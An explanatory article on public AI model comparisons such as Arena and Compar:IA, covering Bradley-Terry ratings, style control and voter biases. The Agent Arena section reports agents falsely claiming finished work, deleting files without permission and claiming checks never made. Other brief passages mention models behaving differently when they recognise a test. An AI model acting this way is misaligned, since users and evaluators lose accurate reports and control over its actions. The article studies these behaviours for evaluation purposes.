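# Engaging and Diagnostic Evaluations in Public Comparisons of AI Models

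## What makes a public comparison of AI models engaging, and what makes it diagnostic?

Public comparisons of AI models are evaluations that anyone can join or watch. Members of the public may write the questions, judge the answers, attack the models or follow a contest between them. A conventional benchmark instead puts a fixed set of questions to each model and publishes the scores. The best-known public comparison is Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. University researchers in California opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena; it later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Developers cite its rankings widely, and according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), consumers and investors also treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality.

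*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which a voter could reasonably favour either answer. A visitor to the site pasted in a multiple-choice biology question asking what to call the change between a plant's haploid form, which has one set of chromosomes, and its diploid form, which has two. Two unnamed models answered. One gave only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". The other gave the same option, then explained the two forms and why the remaining choices were wrong. The visitor could vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Here, the short answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and the long one from Llama-2-13B-chat, a small open model from Meta. The vote enters the ranking as a win, a loss or a tie, with no record of whether the visitor wanted an explanation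 or just the answer.

### The three formats

An arena is any public site that works this way. A battle is one comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt, ended by a vote. On the largest site, according to Arena's *FAQ*, people may submit as many prompts and votes as they like, the software draws a new pair of models after each vote, and only votes that visitors cast before seeing the models' names count towards the ranking.

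In public red-teaming events, members of the public deliberately try to make a model break its rules or cause harm, in order to find weaknesses. Red-teaming traditionally produced a description of those weaknesses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards numbers, above all the attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts), which researchers use to argue that one system is safer than another. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts failed before it. But a rate supports a comparison between two models only if "attempt" and "success" mean the same thing for both, and if the attacks on one were comparable to the attacks on the other.

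In live tournaments, models play games against one another in front of spectators. In prize contests, teams of people enter models or programs for a common task. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), by Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at the contest platform Kaggle, defines an AI competition as a task, scored by an objective function, that independent teams attempt in parallel within a set period. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) also includes a referee that runs every entry on test data the competitors cannot see. Competitions differ from arenas mainly in that nobody's taste affects the score.

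### Engagement and diagnostic value

Engagement is how well an evaluation attracts and keeps participants, spectators and press. Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, planned for it. They left the prompt box empty partly because they believed people would be more willing to take part if they could ask whatever they liked. They also offered more than 50 models for free and kept updating the leaderboard. Votes jumped whenever they added models or published a new ranking. Engagement also includes people who never vote. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Orr and Kang, who describe benchmarks as a "technological spectacle" through which companies market their products and say people increasingly approach AI research as a "sport".

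The diagnostic value of a result is how well it shows which model is better at a specific skill, by how much, and why. An evaluation can do well on one of these and fail on another.

The first part is construct validity, which is whether a score measures the quality that its publishers say it measures. A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, as one can height; examples are mathematical ability and safety. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, split construct validity into narrower checks of whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the quality, whether the score predicts performance in real settings, and whether it agrees with other tests of the same quality and only with those. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the last check with two mathematics tests, MATH and FrontierMath. If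 scores on one correlate with scores on the other no more strongly than with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to think the two tests measure mathematics in particular. In a deliberately absurd example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a researcher defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measures it without error, but learns nothing about safety.

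The validity of an arena rating depends on the claim it is used to support. A high rating is good evidence that the site's visitors preferred the model's answers on the prompts they typed. It is weaker evidence that the model is more truthful or more capable, and anyone making that claim has to show that visitors' preferences reflect those qualities.

An evaluation is reliable if repeating it with new voters and new prompts would give much the same result. Reliability is easy to confuse with validity because a lack of either produces wrong rankings, but collecting more data only fixes a lack of reliability. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be flawed because the time periods differ.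 *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid evaluation.

Statistical power, the chance that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size, depends on the models being compared as well as on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out that when today's best models perform similarly, even a well-designed leaderboard separates them poorly.

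*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) contrasts competitive testing, which ranks entrants, with what J. N. Hooker in 1995 called "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments. An arena vote is a poor experiment for finding out why one model won, because the two answers differ in many ways at once. Breaking the votes down by subject can partly explain the result. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena judgments from April to July 2025 by topic. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, yet three of them were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The overall ranking would have misled a reader choosing a model for that work.

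### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena began with nine models, about 4,700 votes and the Elo system from chess. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that could handle many models even without enough votes on every pair, place a new model after relatively few battles, and rank all the models in a single order. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the result depends partly on the sequence of games. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of a model should not change. The site later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes together. Chiang and colleagues judged it better for statistical estimation.

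The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. As a rises further above b, the exponential term shrinks and the probability approaches 1. The formula is simpler when written as odds, with A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing equal to exp(a − b). If A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the best estimate of a − b is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

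With dozens of models, the software uses maximum likelihood, which finds the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. The ranking can then compare models that have rarely been paired. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 and B beats a third model, C, at the same odds, the differences in strength add up and the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of about 69%. This assumes that one strength per model can account for every pairing. Voters could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, since different pairs may bring out different merits, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle.

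Arenas publish the strengths as rating points, on the chess scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. To convert, one multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. In rating points the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate of the leader |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
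| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 10-point lead amounts to about 514 wins in 1,000 battles, instead of an even 500. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, gives a sample top ten from a 2025 dataset. The leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 1,124 points and an earlier preview of the same model has 1,098, which implies that the leader would win about 54% of battles between the two. The leader is 63 points ahead of the tenth-place model, which implies a win rate of 59% against it.

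The model ratings predict results only through the differences between them, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. The site therefore has to fix the scale by choosing a reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena set one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. It also reports that each tie counts as half a win and half a loss, which makes the "win rate" in the formula an expected score, as in chess. Ties and "both bad" verdicts made up 27.5% of the votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, so a model with an expected score of 54% may win well under half its battles outright.

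The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes tests in which rankings fitted with the Bradley-Terry model were accurate only when every AI model had been in a similar number of comparisons. LMArena's current code reweights the data to treat AI models with fewer comparisons fairly. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model, called style control, also adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

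A difference in rank may reflect only a small difference in win rate. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, Arena's first-ranked model won 58% of the time against the twentieth. By the formula, that is a gap of roughly 56 points over nineteen places, or 3 points per place on average, and a model with a 3-point lead wins 50.4% of battles. Users are unlikely to notice a difference of one place in everyday use. Arena now prints a range of plausible ranks beside each model's place.

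### Why the two aims pull apart

Much of what attracts people to these events also takes a decision out of the organisers' hands.

Visitors write their own prompts, so they decide what the test covers, and the measured gap between two models depends on what they ask. When Chiang and colleagues compared models on samples of 30 prompts per topic, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and 23 points on the rating scale. The samples are small, but the difference is much too large to attribute to chance. An overall rating averages over whatever mixture of subjects visitors bring, and Jung and colleagues found that mixture uneven, with about 30% of prompts concerning programming and software development. More than 1,000 prompts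 consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. A stock question about the number of r's in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

Voting also has to be quick, or volunteers will not do it often. Chiang and colleagues chose a plain comparison of two answers because they could not hold thousands of strangers to a common scoring standard. When they asked graduate students to judge some of the same comparisons carefully, checking facts with a search engine, each comparison took three to five minutes. Anyone can vote, so voters are self-selected, and the founders expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Entry is fairly open to developers as well. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a company to try several unreleased variants under code names before making any of them public. Visitors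 can therefore try new models early, while the company learns which ones they prefer.

Finally, prizes and prestige can lead competitors to raise their scores in ways that make a comparison less diagnostic. Sculley and colleagues report from more than a decade of Kaggle contests that teams exploit, knowingly or not, anything that gives an advantage on the leaderboard. In a contest to detect artificial signals hidden in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so competitors could work out the labels from the timestamps. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Arena met the same problem in April 2025. It said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human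 voters and should have made this clearer.

Engagement and diagnostic value are separate properties, so they need not conflict. A test can be dull and still measure poorly. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, nearly all without any crowd or spectacle, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Popular contests can also be rigorous. Sculley and colleagues cite earlier research on Kaggle in which public leaderboards, open to thousands of teams, predicted the order of entrants on hidden data remarkably well. They did their work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and the finding comes from contests with an objective score, which an open-ended chat lacks. Still, it shows that a crowd of competitors need not ruin a measurement when the organisers control the test data. Some features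 serve both aims. Hiding the models' names until after the vote keeps brand loyalty out of the result and gives the visitor a small surprise at the end of every battle.

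## What does mass participation give that a fixed test cannot?

A fixed test starts to lose value once it is published. The questions spread across the web, developers train new models on that text, and a later model may score well because it has already seen the answers. An arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, because visitors write new prompts every day. Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from the investment firm Contrary, reports that about 75% of each day's prompts were new in December 2024. The rest presumably include stock questions that developers can prepare for, such as the one about "strawberry".

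A model may also recognise a well-known test and behave differently while taking it. When Arena announced new funding in October 2026, it argued that fixed benchmarks fail once models discover they are being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena sells an alternative to fixed benchmarks, but its reasoning is plausible, because a visitor who wants help with a spreadsheet types much the same prompt on Arena as anywhere else.

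Visitors also bring tasks that a test author probably wouldn't think of. In Arena's Agent Mode, models act as agents, working through a job in many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. Arena counted 160,480 tasks there in one week of 2026. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. The heaviest sessions included work on an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a website of sports broadcasts. Public red-teaming has the same advantage, since attackers can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for.

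By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people in more than 100 languages. But about 77% of the conversations were in English and about 5% were in Chinese, which left few votes for each of the other languages.

### Blind judges, and whether they are good ones

Developers often have a language model grade open-ended answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. But Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose them. Human voters have no answers of their own in the comparison, and they do not know which model wrote each answer.

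Hiding the models' names does not remove every clue. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. The votes favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, and they also favoured the answer on the left. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena now estimates both effects as extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model so that they do not distort the ratings.

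The founders also checked the crowd's judgement against that of experts. For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues used samples of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B-chat or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were the fact-checking graduate students, who, like the crowd, voted without seeing the models' names. The crowd's vote matched an individual expert's between 72% and 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pairing and 90% on the other, so some of the disagreement came from prompts with no single best answer. The researchers attributed most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

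That was a good result for unpaid strangers who could vote in seconds, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Both pairings compared a strong model with a clearly weaker one, while today's leading models are closer in strength and answer harder questions.

### A test without a top mark

A fixed test has a maximum score. When the best models all come close to it, the test can no longer rank them and somebody has to write a harder one. Arena ratings have no maximum, because visitors only judge which of two answers is better in each battle, and they can ask harder questions as models improve.

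Visitors also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A change in who was voting cannot fully explain this, because the same voters, tracked through identifiers based on their network addresses, became harsher over time.

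The rankings were much steadier. During 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Over the whole period the models on the site improved a great deal. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so voters' standards had risen roughly as fast as the models had improved.

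This is good for a ranking, which needs only relative judgements. It is a problem for anyone who reads "both are bad" as an absolute verdict, because a model that never changes will appear to get worse. An arena also may not separate the leaders, even though it has no maximum score. Arena's first-ranked model, for example, had a win rate of only 58% over its twentieth.

### From student project to company

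Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang were doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, when they launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. They ran it under LMSYS, a research group, and worked closely with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks. The public record of battles begins on 24 April 2023 and included 1.8 million battles by mid-August 2024.

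The next month the project moved to its own website under the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. The founders set up a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the following month. In January 2026 they shortened the name to Arena. Arena explained that the site had "outgrown the 'LM'" (language model). The site then had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

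The platform had more than 10 million monthly visitors by the end of June 2026. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, gave running totals of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Any one ranking uses far fewer votes. According to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, the main text leaderboard used 5,781,909 votes across 339 models on 11 April 2026. That averages about 34,000 battles per model, since each battle involves two models. The 82 million probably also includes votes on the image, video and code leaderboards, and votes that do not count towards a ranking.

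### Boards that do not rely on a vote between two answers

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, ranks models on whole jobs. A visitor gives an agent a task, the software picks the model at random, and Arena records what happens. Nobody compares two answers. The site launched with five signals, which it scored separately and then averaged. After two revisions in the autumn, they stood as follows in October 2026:

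| Signal | What raises a model's score |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" rather than "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | The agent needs few corrections and acts on those it receives |
| Bash Reliability | Few of the agent's commands fail in Bash, a text-based command line |
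| Tool hallucination | The agent does not try to use tools that do not exist |

The score on each signal is an estimated treatment effect, as in a medical trial:

effect of model m = (average outcome with m) − (average outcome under the baseline)

The baseline is normally an even mixture of the available models. If users approve 60% of tasks under the baseline and 66% of the tasks that one model handles, that model's effect is +6 percentage points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If users chose the models themselves, they might give their hardest tasks to the models they trusted most, which would make those models look worse.

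Unlike a single vote, separate signals can help explain a result by showing a developer whether its model mishandles commands or ignores corrections. The ranking still applies to each model as run inside Arena's own harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. Arena plans to randomise parts of the harness too, but its first leaderboard varied only the main model.

The early signals also had flaws. Steerability at first counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right earned no credit. The command-line signal likewise excluded sessions without errors. Arena corrected the first problem in September and the second in October, when many models' scores shifted. It updated the definitions again in November and introduced a new Agent Arena Index. Arena published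 these changes, so readers can see what each score measured at the time, but old and new scores may not measure the same thing.

Confirmed success, praise and steerability still depend on whether the user is satisfied, and a satisfied user can be wrong. Arena found agents that left part of a job undone and presented it as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who does not notice may well click "approve". The Alignment Index, which Arena launched in October 2026, directly measures deceptive claims of completion, along with actions the user did not authorise and false attribution, such as crediting a statement to the wrong source. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. According to Arena, even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

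Arena also made two additions to its older boards in July 2026. One is a ranking that combines human preference with factual accuracy. The other, AutoEval, gives a new model a provisional rating before enough people have voted. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these ratings come from reward models, which are trained on millions of past Arena votes to predict human preferences. AutoEval is faster than waiting for voters, but it loses some of the crowd's usefulness because its predictions reflect what people liked in the past. The study by Chen and colleagues suggests that voters' standards change.

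### Who pays for the leaderboard

Visitors use the site for free. Grants and donations supported the project at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) was $30 million when Arena announced a funding round in January 2026 and $100 million by June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

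Arena charges customers by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, and the voters are unpaid. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares the business to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, acknowledges that the income depends on use and is not recurring (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Arena's revenue could therefore fall quickly if a large developer stopped testing.

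Zhang lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among Arena's main customers, so Arena depends financially on some of the companies it ranks. These companies compete for the top of the leaderboard. According to The Next Web (2026), developers and laboratories consult the rankings before releases and product decisions.

Arena answers that it is neutral. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* quotes its promise, made when it became a company, that its leaderboard "will never be biased towards (or against) any provider". Some of Arena's rules support this promise. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, once the site starts testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, and the site publishes the score whatever it is. The company also publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can audit the results.

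None of this suggests that customers can buy a higher rank, and Arena would have little to sell if people believed they could. The more realistic worry is about Arena's judgement calls, such as how often each model appears in battles, when to retire a model, and how much developers may test in private before a release. In April 2025, competitors alleged that Arena had helped selected companies game the rankings, which Arena strongly denied. A partial release of votes lets outsiders check the calculations but is less help in checking these decisions.

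Arena also sells a product of its own, Max, a router that sends each request to whichever model suits it best. Arena advertises the latest version by citing its performance in Agent Arena, so the company is judging its own product as well as its customers'.

### A publicly funded arena

France runs an arena, Compar:IA, that does not depend on payments from developers. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, DINUM, opened it to the public in October 2024. It works much like Arena. *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes the set-up and uses Compar:IA's data to study how presentation relates to winning. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

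The site offers several ways to choose the models. In the French-language data, 72% of the votes that picked a winner came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that visitors chose themselves. Another mode pairs a large model with a small one so people can see whether the small one is good enough. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not of accuracy or technical capability.

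Compar:IA releases its data under open licences. The July 2026 edition holds 641,277 turns of conversation and about 208,000 user reactions, covering at least 119 models. That is a small fraction of the votes behind Arena's text leaderboard, but it is large for French-language data, since French made up only a very small share of Chatbot Arena's early traffic. Because Compar:IA is publicly funded, it can publish an unwelcome result without losing a customer. Public funding does not guarantee impartiality, though, since a government may want its own country's companies to do well.

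## Which features of an answer win votes?

Longer answers tend to win. On Showdown, an arena run by the data company Scale AI, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RSI Arena* that the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Their voters, at a conference and online, were comparing language models that AI agents had trained.

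Neither figure proves that voters like length for its own sake. Stronger models may write more, and a full explanation needs more words than a bare result. The same doubt applies to headings, bullet points and bold text, which are more common in longer answers.

### Style control, step by step

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced style control, a way to adjust for these features. It adds the differences in presentation between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression, which otherwise contains only the identities of the two models.

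For each battle, the software counts four things in each answer: tokens, headers, list elements and passages in bold. The last three come from markdown, a notation that chat sites turn into formatted text. The software then converts each pair of counts into a relative difference:

(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 scores 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 scores 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases, because readers are far more likely to notice the second. Next, the software rescales each difference so that 1 means one standard deviation, a measure of how much that difference typically varies across battles. If z₁ to z₄ are the four rescaled differences, the formula becomes

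P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The strengths a and b are the same kind of number as before. Each γ is a style coefficient that measures how strongly one feature goes with winning. The software estimates all the strengths and coefficients together, then publishes the strengths as adjusted ratings. When two answers match in length and formatting, every z is zero and only the strengths remain. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as a way to estimate what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

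Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. In the ordinary rating model, the gap in strength is about 0.41, or 70 rating points. If the length coefficient is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41, leaving 0.16, or 27 points. With the adjusted ratings, A's predicted win rate is about 54% when both answers are the same length.

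The regression can estimate the coefficient because a model's answers vary in length between battles. The coefficient is positive if models win more often when they write more than they usually do against a given rival.

In the 2024 data, the length coefficient was 0.249 and the three markdown coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. A one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of winning, or a 56% chance in an otherwise even contest. Adjusting the rankings for length and markdown left the top model in place, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

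### How arenas use it now

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. That August, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, which ranks models that consult the web before answering. It returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emoji and to an answer's tone, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

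Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because slower answers won more often on Showdown. The company suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it did not measure may explain the pattern.

Compar:IA also turns style control on by default, and this setting can change which company appears to lead. On 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 up from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium, a French model, down from 2nd to 28th.

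The coefficients also differ between arenas. Huang and colleagues estimated them separately for the two rounds of their experiment and set them beside the 2024 values:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

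Much of the change between the two rounds could be chance, since the estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes. Chance is a less likely explanation for the list coefficient's difference from the 2024 value, because its 95% interval lies well above that value in both rounds. These voters, or the models they were judging, therefore seem to have differed from those on Chatbot Arena. An arena that used another site's coefficients could make the wrong corrections.

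### What the French votes show

Zilinskas and colleagues examined features beyond length and markdown. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, from Compar:IA's July 2026 data, and rated the 116 models with at least 100 battles. French votes are a useful check on the earlier work because arena data come mostly from English speakers, an imbalance that *compar:IA* (2026) gives as a reason for building the site.

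The researchers first reconstructed what each voter had seen, leaving out any text that came after the vote, as happened in 11.2% of battles. They then measured five kinds of formatting, answer length, and several language features, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

The share of distinct words in a text measures how varied its vocabulary is, but it falls as the text gets longer because common words repeat. The researchers therefore calculated the share within a window of 50 tokens, moved the window through the answer and took the average. This average was almost unrelated to the answer's total length.

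The table shows the change in an answer's odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature. All estimates adjust for which models were being compared. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
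| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The last column shows the joint model, which uses the 127,092 battles with every measurement available. Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many bullet points is usually long and usually contains bold text, so a regression that includes only bullet points attributes some of the effect of the other features to them. Even the joint model can't fully separate these effects. The estimates for bold text and varied vocabulary were the most robust to changes in the model.

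These advantages are small in a single battle. Eleven per cent higher odds raise the chance of winning an even contest to 52.6%, which is a lead of 18 rating points. The vocabulary figure corresponds to 27 points. On a leaderboard where neighbouring models may be three points apart, either advantage could still move a model up several places.

Voters who choose the answer with more varied vocabulary may be responding to richer prose, or to specific terms that show the model has addressed the question. Excluding capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, reduced the association to 13.3%. Without common function words, it was 11.7%.

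Length mattered more among shorter answers, where an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning. Among longer answers, the odds were only 6.3% higher, and vocabulary mattered more. The median answer was 691 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

Bold text was also much less strongly associated with winning in conversations with more than one turn. In a model with only formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the voter had sent a single message, and 7.4% higher odds when the voter had sent several. In the joint model, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The vocabulary association barely changed. Voters may rely on layout when they know little else about the two models, and less once they have seen each model answer a follow-up. But people choose whether to continue a conversation,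 and those who do may differ in their tasks or patience.

Full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adjusting for formatting alone took Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th. Yet the raw and formatting-adjusted ratings predicted different winners in only 5.3% of battles. Many models have such similar ratings that a small change moves a model many places.

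### Do adjusted rankings track capability better?

If formatting distorts the raw ranking, removing its influence might bring the ranking closer to those from tests that ignore formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks that do not use arena votes. Their main comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure from the research group Epoch AI. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

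| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
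| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, but every 95% interval for the change included zero. For the Epoch index, the interval ran from −0.079 to +0.054, so agreement may have improved or worsened slightly. A big improvement is unlikely there and on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, but the intervals for ARC-AGI-2 and Aider Polyglot, with ten models each, are too wide to rule one out. The seven declines are not independent results, because many of the same models appear in several rows.

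The test also left out the most dramatic cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because neither was among the 38 models matched to the Epoch index. Already believing that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model is not evidence that the adjustment works, though it will make the adjusted ranking seem more plausible.

The same researchers compared Compar:IA with LMArena's preference rankings. Adjusting for formatting slightly raised the correlation in all four of these comparisons, but those intervals included zero too.

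Benchmarks cannot fully settle this, because a mathematics test gives no credit for a clear explanation. A ranking could therefore lose some of its bias and still agree no better with the test. But the negative result does rule out the common shortcut of treating the adjusted ranking as the true order of capability with the effects of presentation removed, since these data contain no evidence for that.

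### Bias, or part of a good answer?

Style control removes a bias if voters are swayed by presentation regardless of what an answer says, but it takes away credit a model has earned if good structure is part of a good answer. The regression produces the same coefficients in both cases. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models which format more have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which is expected in either case.

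The case for bias is strongest where an answer's presentation is an accident of the set-up. Scale AI found that some OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini, often returned text with little markdown when called through OpenAI's API. Scale AI showed that output unchanged, and the models tended to rank lower. Adjusting for markdown alone lifted o3 from 9th to 5th. A customer could probably have fixed the layout with one line of instructions, so the lower rank seems a poor measure of what the model could do.

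People also reward phrasing that has little to do with substance. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found in preference data that human raters more often chose responses containing "rather than", even after controlling for length. The effect was modest, and those responses may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding illustrates a weakness of style control, which can adjust only for features that someone has thought to count.

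But some of the French results look more like judgement than bias. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on requests for code and 6.1% lower odds on requests for prose writing. Bold text was associated with winning in most kinds of task but showed no clear benefit in translation, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. Voters swayed by decoration alone would be expected to favour it in every kind of task. The researchers sorted the tasks by keyword, a method they had not validated, so these patterns are only suggestive.

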